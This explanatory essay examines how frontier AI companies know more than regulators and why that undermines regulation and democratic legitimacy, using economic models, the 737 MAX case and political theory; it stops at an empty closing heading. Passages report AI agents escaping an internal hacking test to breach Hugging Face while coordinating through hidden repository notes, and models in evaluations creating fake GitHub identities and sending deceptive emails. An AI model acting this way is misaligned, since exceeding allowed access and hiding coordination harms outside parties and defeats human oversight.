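# Democratic legitimacy and the information gap between AI companies and public regulators

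## What do AI companies know that public authorities do not?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems and hold most of the detailed knowledge about them. Governments that want to regulate the systems, and citizens whose lives the systems may change, depend largely on what the companies report. This is an information gap, which economists call an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows facts that the other needs and cannot easily find out. The gap matters for safety and for democratic legitimacy, the right of a decision-maker to decide for others. That right depends partly on whether people can judge the reasons for a decision and hold the decision-maker to account, and both are hard without information. Concern about the gap predates today's chatbots. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Rockefeller Foundation's essay *Ethics and self-regulation are not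 enough* argued that technology companies were using trade-secret law to keep information from lawmakers, academics and citizens.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, summarise a contract and plan a chemistry experiment. California law defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,000 years to do that many, so frontier developers, the companies that train these models, run many thousands of chips at once. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

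A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the model text, has it predict what comes next and adjusts the parameters after each error. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's AI institute, reports that the leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens (word fragments) for more than 100 days. Further training, on worked examples and on tasks that reward good results, then turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent that carries out long tasks by itself.

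Engineers don't write a model's skills down as rules, so the company has to test the model to find out what it can do. These tests are called capability evaluations, especially when they cover dangerous abilities such as breaking into a computer network. Before giving customers access, the company usually adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of it going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to things like experiments, machine-generated training data and unreleased models. Much of what a developer knows, such as which methods failed and how earlier versions behaved, presumably comes from this other work.

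### Which authorities can compel, and which only test

Four public bodies come up often in debates about the information gap. The main difference between them is that regulators have legal power over companies, while public institutes can only test what companies agree to hand over.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the clearest example of a regulator. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information that August.

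Under SB 53, a 2025 state law, large frontier developers must send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's Attorney General can sue companies that don't comply. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the Office receives only summaries, not the test data behind them. The law also gives the Office no independent way to check the summaries.

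The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test AI models. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and it announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Yet nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026), which adds that the British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers. The US government has since renamed CAISI, with "Super Intelligence" in the new name, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

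Washington can compel AI companies in other ways. On 12 June 2026, after a demonstration that users could strip the safeguards from Anthropic's models, the administration put export controls on two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It later lifted the controls, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*, which defends the policy. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that its results affected the outcome. If that account is right, the officials with power over the model did not rely on those who understood it, who had no such power themselves.

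### Five kinds of private knowledge

A frontier developer has five kinds of information that outsiders lack: which models exist, what they can do, how the company made them, how its own staff use them, and what has gone wrong.

An AI company can know that a model exists before public authorities do. The public learned of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, earlier than the company had intended because of a badly configured content management system, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post on the security of internal models. Without the mistake, the company would have chosen when to reveal the model.

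Capabilities are even harder to see from outside. A developer can test a model at every stage of training and with the safeguards switched off, whereas most outsiders can test only the finished product, which refuses many of the requests that would show the most it can do. Government testers see somewhat more, since companies often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, but they tend to get a model late. In August 2026 the White House and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary and unpublished framework for government review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies may submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and that officials want it as close to launch-ready as possible. Only the developer knows what the model could do in the months before that.

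AI companies disclose less about their methods and data than they used to. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 80 were released without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of the most resource-intensive models. The EU AI Office sent part of its first round of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Computing power is a partial exception, because outsiders can estimate it from hardware and usage patterns even when a company does not disclose it.

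The fourth kind concerns internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. Some facts about this are public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI generates about 90 percent of the company's internal code, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. These figures show the scale of use, but a regulator can't learn from them which systems the agents can alter or how much of their work a person reviews.

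AI companies may also know about failures that public authorities do not. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped an internal test of hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's researchers later traced the episode back to early May. Nolan reports that agents struggling with their security tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and that the notes grew into a kind of message board for sharing partial exploits and dividing up work. Because the repository belonged to OpenAI, no outsider could have noticed.

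The breach came days before the EU's enforcement powers took effect (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later wrote a 91-page account of the incident. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told a panel that they had worked unpaid and without all the relevant files (*A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). He concluded that outsiders still do not know how deep the hack went into OpenAI's own systems.

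### Why the knowledge sits in companies

The plainest reason AI companies know more is that they have more money for computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Part of this money pays for serving customers, so the totals overstate what the companies spend on learning about their models. Even so, public budgets are far smaller. At Anthropic's rate of spending, CAISI's yearly allocation of $10 million would last a little over two hours. Frazier calls the result a "tokenocracy", in which only those with access to the chips can do the research needed to hold the companies to account.

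Pay also draws AI researchers to companies. Stock-based compensation at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fortune (2026). Universities cannot match that. The University of Chicago working paper *Attention and Money Is All You Need* followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking their publications to US census data on employment. It found that the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the difference in 2001.

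So the people moved, and the research moved with them. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used data on 150,000 computer scientists and found a major shift of AI talent to the top technology firms between 2005 and 2020, most of it before any of today's frontier models existed. By 2025 industry was producing 87 of the notable models in Stanford HAI's count and universities just one. (The count rests on a hand-picked database and is not a census, but a ratio like that would survive a lot of correction.)

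Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. An academic who discovers why a training method works has good reason to publish, because academic careers depend on it. A company that makes the same discovery has an advantage only until its rivals learn of it, so it has reason to keep the finding secret. Regulators then can't read about it either, even if the company only meant to keep it from competitors.

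### Released models and internal ones

Companies lose some of this information advantage once they release a model. Users complain about its errors, researchers probe it for weaknesses, rivals compare it with their own products, and journalists report what goes wrong. None of them needs more permission from the developer than an ordinary account. A regulator with no special powers can therefore learn a fair amount by reading what these people publish.

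Kwon and Casper's central argument is that an internally deployed model produces none of these signals, because its users are employees. Outsiders learn about the model mostly when the company decides to tell them. A power to demand test results is of little use to an official who doesn't know the model exists. Other dangerous industries work differently. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the regulator before they begin testing.

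A model can harm the public even if it is never released. Internal versions often run with fewer restrictions than the ones customers get. Companies keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research. They may also give internal systems permissions that no outside customer has, such as changing experimental code or starting new training runs. What companies do with internal models affects later releases too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the goal of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. If models do a growing share of the work of designing their successors, the public will first see a released model after many of the important choices have been made.

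The public may also wait a long time to see a new model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it kept back for months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) took this as typical. That April, Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had described internal deployment as a critical blind spot. IAPS's more recent *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for developers who must now report on the risks of internal use, also starts from the fact that outsiders can see little of how companies use their best models.

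Outsiders have occasionally learned about AI companies' internal models, but by accident. Word of Mythos Preview leaked, and the Hugging Face breach came to light only after AI agents had reached someone else's servers. Officials still cannot see how internal models behave in routine use, which they would need to know to judge whether something unusual was happening.

### What nobody knows yet

AI companies also lack some of the knowledge that regulators lack. In cybersecurity evaluations run by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These actions included creating fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute knew the circumstances well, because it had set up the test itself, deliberately given the models internet access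 and switched off key safeguards. Nolan reports that its researchers still say they do not fully understand why the models turned from the test environment to real targets.

An AI company can easily look up the number of parameters in a model or the log of an internal incident, and a legal order could make it disclose them. But training produces billions of numbers and no explanation of why the model acts as it does, so there is no such explanation for an order to obtain. The developer has to investigate its own product by experiment, much as an outsider would, though with far better access.

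Companies also lack a good deal of information that they could get by running tests. One example is how a model behaves after a month of small internal changes. A disclosure duty, meaning a legal obligation to hand over specified information, covers only what a company already has on file. To learn more, an authority must be able to run its own experiments or make the company run them. Of the four bodies, only the EU AI Office has a legal right to access the models for that purpose.

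## Why does a regulator that knows less regulate worse?

A regulator that can't tell how dangerous a model is can mistakenly allow a dangerous model to be released or hold back a safe one. An example with invented numbers shows how easily it can switch from one mistake to the other. Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth 10 to society, releasing a dangerous one is worth −200, and holding a model back is worth 0. The developer knows which kind of model it has, but the regulator knows only how often models like it are dangerous.

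Suppose releasing a safe model is worth 10, releasing a dangerous one is worth −200, blocking a model is worth 0, and the regulator can't tell which models are dangerous. If 4 percent are dangerous, a release is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6 on average, so the regulator approves every model, including the dangerous ones. If 6 percent are dangerous, the average falls to −2.6 and the regulator blocks every model, including the 94 percent that are safe. If the regulator knew what the developer knows, it would release the safe models and block the others.

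| Share of models that are dangerous | What the uninformed regulator does | Average value | Average value with full knowledge | Cost of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Releases all | 1.6 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| 6% | Releases none | 0 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

The switch comes at just under 4.8 percent, so a small change in what the regulator believes turns a lax policy into an overcautious one. Real regulators can also delay a release or attach conditions to it, which reduces the losses but doesn't remove them. Still, in the example a company with a safe model also loses when the regulator blocks everything, so people who worry about overregulation have the same reason to want an informed regulator as people who worry about AI.

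### What a company's word is worth

Asking the company does not help the regulator if the company bears too little of the loss from a dangerous model. Suppose the company gains 10 from any release, and a dangerous model causes a loss of 200, of which the company bears only 2 percent and other people bear the rest. The company's share is 4, so it still nets 6 from releasing a dangerous model. A company that merely follows its own interest will therefore say the model is safe whether or not it is, and the regulator learns nothing from the answer.

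When interests differ less sharply, talk can carry some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who cannot check it and then makes a decision that affects them both. The paper shows that the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the receiver can learn more from the message when the two want similar things.

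Suppose a model's danger can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the regulator wants precautions that match the danger exactly. The company wants them 0.1 lower. If the company reported an exact figure, the regulator would assume it was too low and adjust upward, the company would then report a still lower one, and soon the regulator would learn nothing from the reports. The company can credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. If it says "below", the regulator sets precautions at 0.35, the middle of that range, and if it says "above", the regulator sets them at 0.85. A company whose model's danger is exactly 0.7 would want precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85, so no company gains by sending the wrong message. If the company wanted precautions 0.25 lower, the regulator could learn nothing even from this crude report.

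A regulator can discourage lying by penalizing it. In the release example, a false report of "safe" earns the company 6, so the company does better by being honest only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds 6. The penalty must be more than 20 if the chance of detection is 30 percent, and more than 120 if it is 5 percent. Real penalties can be small compared with the value of a release. The maximum under California's frontier AI law, for example, is $1 million per violation.

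It also matters which reports the regulator checks. In *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, Baron and Besanko (1984) studied a firm that reports its expected costs before the regulator sets its price. In the best policy they found, the regulator audits the firm when it reports high costs, which is the report a firm would fake to get a higher price, and orders a refund if the costs turn out lower. By the same logic, an AI regulator should check reports of safety most closely, and it should also ask who is paying the auditor. But the chance of detecting a false report depends on what the regulator can find out. A regulator that can see little needs enormous penalties to deter false reports, and a company that has caused a catastrophe may not have the money to pay them.

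### Buying honest answers

Economists first worked through this problem for monopolies such as water and electricity companies, whose prices the state controls. A regulator wants the price close to cost, but only the firm knows its costs well, and it gains by exaggerating them. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, designed prices and subsidies that depend on the costs the firm reports and give it no reason to lie.

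A regulator that doesn't know a firm's costs has to reward the firm for reporting them honestly. Suppose a firm's cost is either 4 or 6 per unit, and a firm that reports 6 may sell 100 units at 6 each. A firm whose true cost is 4 could report 6 and make a profit of 200, so the regulator has to let it earn at least 200 for an honest report. The regulator can lower that sum by letting firms that report 6 sell only 60 units, which cuts the gain from lying to 120. But then a firm whose cost really is 6 makes 40 fewer units, even if customers would gladly have paid for them. Because the regulator doesn't know the firm's true cost, the public bears the extra profit, the lost output or some of each.

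*Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to that year's economics prize, describes a model that Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole published in 1986. In the model, the regulator can see what a firm spent but can't tell whether a high bill came from difficult conditions or from a manager who didn't try. If the regulator refunds every cost, the manager has no reason to save. If it pays a fixed sum large enough to keep an inefficient firm in business, an efficient firm keeps the difference. The best policy is to offer firms a choice of contracts. The most efficient firm picks a fixed payment, and the others pick contracts that refund part of any overrun. All but the least efficient firms earn some extra profit only because they know more than the regulator, which economists call an information rent.

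Firms have good reason to protect that rent. If the regulator sets terms one period at a time, a firm that reveals low costs in the first period will face tighter terms in the second. If it exaggerates its costs slightly, it loses almost nothing now and keeps some profit later. Laffont and Tirole proved that in this setting no first-period scheme can get every type of firm to reveal its costs. The regulator may even do better by promising to look less often, if firms believe the promise. AI companies could face a similar incentive. If a developer demonstrates a thorough and cheap test for dangerous abilities, next year's rules may require that test, so the developer has some reason not to reveal how cheap it is.

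These results apply only partly to AI. Regulating catastrophic risk is very different from setting the price of water, and the models assume that the firm knows the relevant fact about itself, which AI developers often don't. AI regulators also don't normally pay companies to be candid. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, removed the payments from the Baron–Myerson model and found conditions under which the best policy is a simple price cap. Sometimes the best cap is so low that high-cost firms cannot operate. A regulator that cannot pay for information is left with blunt rules, like the regulator that had to release all models or none.

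### Does silence give a company away?

In a more hopeful theory, firms disclose information voluntarily, so the regulator needs neither payments nor penalties. This theory applies to claims that outsiders can check. The paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes such models, in which people can withhold information but can't lie, from the unverifiable talk that Crawford and Sobel studied.

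Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981. Imagine ten companies whose models have safety scores from 1 to 10, which each company can prove at no cost. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 5.5, so the company with a 10 publishes its score. The average among the other nine is now 5, so the company with a 9 publishes too, then the one with an 8, and so on. The company with a 1 gains nothing by publishing, but outsiders can infer its score from its silence. If companies behaved this way, compulsory disclosure would be a waste of money.

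In practice, many firms stay silent without being penalised for it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists the assumptions behind the theory: disclosure is free, quality can be measured on a single scale, and the audience notices silence and assumes the worst. Most restaurants didn't show customers their hygiene reports until regulations forced them to, and customers kept eating there. According to Dranove and Jin, no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. An AI company with the safest model on the market might hesitate to publish its findings for the same reason.

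The most important assumption for frontier models is probably that everyone knows the company has something to disclose. One reason managers withhold facts that would not help a competitor, according to Dye (1985) in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, is that investors can't be sure the manager has the information. A manager with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

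How many companies can hide this way depends on how many have tested their models. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half of all companies have run the test. Untested models average 50, so outsiders can't treat silence as proof of the worst. Companies that scored above about 41, which is also the average quality of the silent group's models, publish their results, and those that scored lower stay silent among the untested. If nine in ten companies have run the test, and outsiders know it, the cut-off drops to about 24.

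A frontier developer can easily hide like this. When it says nothing about a dangerous ability, it may have run no test, run one and found nothing, or found something alarming. If the model is internal, outsiders may not even know it exists. A rule requiring companies to say which models they have and which tests they have run could therefore lead them to disclose the results too, because silence about the results would start to look suspicious.

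Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work showing that a company that must disclose whatever it finds may choose to test less. A drug maker, for instance, might run fewer studies of side effects. A regulator can avoid this by requiring the tests as well as the results, but then it must know which tests to require.

### Needing information to demand information

A regulator with the power to demand documents still has to know whom to send the demand to. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem that arises when a company uses a model only internally. Normally a regulator decides whether an activity falls under its authority, demands information, checks whether the company has obeyed the law and then enforces it. With an internal model, the first step requires facts that the company holds, such as how much computing power it used in training, what the model can do and whether staff rely on it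 for real work. The regulator can't compel the company to hand over those facts until it has shown that the law covers the company.

One example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request, but officials would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill also bans developers from deploying a model without complying, but the ban applies only once the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore break the law by running a powerful internal system for years, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

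Registration partly solves this problem by letting officials know which companies to watch. New York's RAISE Act, as it stood when Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to file a statement with a state office before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew it every two years. The statement doesn't list the developers' internal models. California has no such register.

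The circle matters more for some companies than for others. Officials don't need a register to know that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, but they could take much longer to notice an obscure company, or a new use of a model inside a well-known company.

### Depending on the companies for knowledge

Even a regulator with the legal power, the right addressee and an honest reply still has to understand the reply, and the people best able to explain it mostly work for the companies. Political scientists and economists call a regulator captured when it ends up serving the industry it oversees. The older theories explain capture by material interests. An industry has a lot at stake in a rule and can organise easily, while the public's stake is spread thinly over millions of people.

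Laffont and Tirole added hidden information to this account in 1991. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes their model, a higher authority such as a legislature relies on an agency that sometimes obtains proof that a firm's costs are low. Disclosure would end the firm's information rent, so the firm is willing to pay the agency to hide the proof, perhaps with a well-paid job later, and will offer more when the rent is larger. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for what it uncovers or by choosing rules that let the firm profit less from hidden information. If the agency finds that costs are high, the firm has no reason to pay for silence, because it is happy for that to be known. So if a captured agency passes on only some of what it learns, the legislature will tend to hear what suits the firm.

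Regulators can be captured without bribes or job offers. Engstrom (2013) contrasts material theories of capture with newer theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry somehow brings regulators round to its own way of thinking. This kind of capture is hard to prove, since a regulator may agree with a company because the company is right. In AI, though, some of the regulator's dependence on companies is written into the rules. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, signatories define their own risk tiers and their own criteria for acceptable risk, as Kwon and Casper note. An official who reads a signatory's report then has to argue in categories the company chose, about tests the company designed.

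A regulator can also have too much information. Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that companies can gain control of American rule-making by flooding agencies with technical material. US law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives on a proposed rule and sets almost no limit on length or relevance. Companies send letters, studies, memoranda and petitions, and overstretched staff have to work through them. Public-interest groups, which might have pointed out errors and irrelevant material, run out of money and experts and drop out, so a company can win by outlasting the other participants without having to persuade them.

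Wagner calls this information capture. Unlike the capture described in older accounts, it works even on officials who are determined to resist. It can also happen when no company intends it, because a cautious company submits everything it has. Wagner developed the argument from pollution rules at the Environmental Protection Agency, so it fits AI best where agencies write detailed technical rules and invite comments. As in the conditions she describes, the issues in AI regulation are certainly technical and hard to explain to the public or to donors. AI companies also sell products that can cheaply produce a thousand pages of competent technical prose.

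Her argument implies that closing the information gap means ensuring a regulator has the few facts that bear on its decision and staff who can recognise them. A regulator that receives ten thousand pages and has three people to read them may be no better placed to decide than one that receives nothing.

### What the aviation regulator did not know about the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has powers that no AI regulator can match. No new type of airliner can carry passengers in the United States until the FAA has certified it. But the FAA could never hire enough engineers to do all the technical work itself, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to do much of it on its behalf.

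Boeing's 737 MAX was an update of an older plane, with larger engines that changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The company wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if they needed that training. According to the House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, Boeing staff had proposed in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They noted that calling it a new function could mean more certification and training work.

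Later in development, Boeing changed the MCAS software so that it could act at low speeds and move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of the original 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not. The House committee found that Boeing had also withheld a simulator result in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds.

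The FAA did not require simulator training, and the manuals of US airlines did not mention the MCAS software. On flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each plane activated MCAS. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Missing information explains only part of this. A better-informed FAA might have demanded a safer design in 2016. But by late 2018, after the first crash, the agency had the decisive facts: it knew what MCAS did, and it estimated that there could be about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It still chose to let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix.

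In January 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines and to the families of the dead. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, equal to the agreement's estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain of getting caught. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022 after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS either.

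## What does democratic legitimacy require of decisions about a transformative technology?

Before the first crash, passengers had little reason to doubt the FAA's decision to certify the 737 MAX. They accepted it without knowing what Boeing had kept from the agency, so their acceptance doesn't show that the FAA and Boeing had the right to decide as they did. Political theorists use "legitimacy" for both acceptance and that right. In the sense that comes from the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if the people subject to it believe it has the right to decide for them. Philosophers more often ask whether it actually has that right, and democratic legitimacy is legitimacy in this second sense.

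*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense and argues that AI companies can't count on good performance to win acceptance. Social media let far more people speak and organise, yet the public came to question why a few firms should set the rules for speech. A safe and useful AI model could cause similar resentment if people never learn who set its rules or why.

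The information gap can raise public acceptance of a company's decisions while weakening its right to make them. A company that hides a failure may keep the public's trust while deserving it less, so a survey finding high trust in AI companies would not settle whether they have the right to decide for everyone. Acceptance still has practical value, because people who think a government has the right to decide will often obey rules they dislike, even when they could easily break them. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) argues that without such beliefs, a government would either be ineffective or have to run a police state.

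### Participation, results and process

Scharpf, a German political scientist, divides the arguments for a democratic government's right to decide into two kinds. A government has input legitimacy to the extent that its decisions respond to what citizens want, and output legitimacy to the extent that its policies solve problems citizens share. In his view, strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in the other.

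Citizens need information to influence decisions about a technology and to judge the results. They can't ask their representatives to permit or forbid something they have never heard of, so they need to know which decisions are coming and who will make them. To judge the results, they must be able to find out about failures as well as successes. Safeguards against rare disasters are harder to judge than bus services, because a year without a catastrophe may mean that the safeguards worked or that everyone was lucky. To tell the difference, people would need to know about near misses and failed tests, which a company can easily keep to itself.

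In the tradition Scharpf describes, output legitimacy depends not only on good results but also on courts, independent agencies and other institutions that stop rulers from serving themselves. But each body that can block a decision makes it harder for a government to act, including against a new danger. Scharpf argues that independent agencies are compatible with democracy because legislatures set their purposes and can pass an ordinary law to reverse their choices or end their independence. A legislature can use that power sensibly only if it learns what the agency is doing.

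In 2013, Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added a third standard, the quality of the process between input and output. Schmidt, a political scientist, calls this "throughput" and judges it by how well the process works, whether the people in charge are accountable, how transparent it is, and who gets to take part. She suggests that a good process won't persuade the public to forgive bad policy or the lack of a say, but a corrupt, biased or incompetent one can discredit even a popular and effective decision. If she is right, an AI company can't earn the right to decide for everyone by running a careful internal review, but a government could lose public support for a sound decision by letting the company write the test. Schmidt drew the idea from the European Union, where elected governments back most decisions, so it may not apply unchanged to companies.

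### Reasons that citizens can judge

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that a government whose citizens disagree deeply about religion and morality may use its power only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could be expected to endorse. When basic questions are at stake, officials should give what he called public reasons, which draw on common sense, widely shared political values and undisputed scientific findings.

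Suppose a minister approves a powerful new AI model and says, "Our tests put the risk below the level that parliament set." Citizens can judge that reason if someone they have grounds to trust can examine the tests. If the minister instead says, "The company assures us that it is safe, and the results are confidential," citizens have to take the decision on faith, though it may be correct in either case.

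Rawls's condition that public justifications appeal only to undisputed science is hard to meet for AI, because experts disagree about the largest risks. A minister who followed it strictly would have few facts to appeal to. More realistically, the minister could describe the disagreement openly and defend a decision that makes sense despite it, which again requires the public to know what the experts disagree about.

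Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that this account and several others implicitly assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Rost is concerned about a future superintelligence whose reasoning nobody could follow, and thinks this problem would need new political theory. The information gap is a milder problem, because people could often follow the reasons for a company's decision if the company told them.

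### Power that people can contest

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even if the power holder never uses it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes all day, but only because the master lets him. Pettit calls this condition domination and defines freedom as non-domination.

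In Pettit's view, a state can use force without dominating anyone if its citizens share control over it equally. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that people who object to a public decision need grounds on which to challenge it, a channel for the complaint and a forum that will hear it properly. *On the People's Terms* (2012) offers a rough test. If a decision goes against you, you should be able to attribute it to bad luck rather than to someone else's will ruling over yours. A council's decision to build a bypass on a family's street may pass this test if the council chose the route by a fair procedure that the family could have challenged.

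People need information before they can do any of this. The family can't challenge a route they don't know about, or show that the council ignored its own criteria without knowing those criteria. But information alone does not make people free, since a slave who has read the master's diary is still under the master's power.

### Information, questions and consequences

Accountability has its origins in bookkeeping. After conquering England, William I made property holders declare what they owned, and his agents listed it in the Domesday Book. Today the word mostly describes rulers answering to citizens. Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences.

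By this definition, an AI company that publishes a 200-page safety report is being transparent, but it isn't yet accountable. A specific body has to read the report and be able to ask what is missing, and the company must have something to lose if its answers are poor. The consequences don't have to be fines, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only publish criticism and leave it to parliament to pressure a minister.

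Bovens finds three reasons people value accountability, and each calls for somewhat different information. Voters and parliaments want to control the officials who act for them, so they need to know whether those officials did what they were asked. People who fear abuse of power want to catch wrongdoing, so they need the facts a wrongdoer would hide. Others hope organisations will learn from their mistakes, which requires candid reports of failures, including those that harmed nobody. The last two aims can conflict, because employees who expect punishment may not report a near miss.

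A forum also has to find out who was responsible. In a large organisation, so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders struggle to tell who did what. Bovens, following earlier work, calls this the problem of many hands. Prosecutors faced this problem in the case of the Boeing pilot whom the jury acquitted. An investigator at an AI company might need to learn who approved a test, who saw the result and who decided to go ahead.

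### What makes a technology transformative

A writer who buys a new spelling checker can try it and stop using it if it is bad, so the choice doesn't require a vote. But some technologies affect people far beyond those who buy them. A common definition of "transformative" in AI research comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 applied the word to AI that would bring about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His definition is based on the size of the change. The need for democratic justification depends on who bears the effects and whether they can escape or undo them.

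English hand-loom weavers never chose the power loom, and they couldn't protect their wages by refusing to use one. Within a few decades their old trade could not come back, because factories, towns and prices had adjusted to the new machines. Mill owners also gained power over workers who had once set their own hours. Britain as a whole eventually became much richer, which favours the loom if we judge it by output, but the weavers had no vote in the matter and many of them died poor.

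Each of these features removes a protection that people have against ordinary products. Customers can normally leave a product they dislike, and if they can't, they need a say in decisions about it. If a change is hard to reverse, punishing whoever caused it won't restore what people lost. If the technology also gives its owners great power, they may be able to resist later attempts to control them. Companies usually sell consumer products first, and the law changes after complaints, but that order offers less protection here.

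Scharpf's work supports requiring a stronger justification for policies that interfere with life, liberty or property, or violate people's deepest values, than for policies that leave most people better off without hurting anybody. The same standard applies to blocking a technology. If a government delays an AI system that would have found a cure, a patient who dies as a result did not choose the delay and can't reverse it.

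### Collingridge's dilemma

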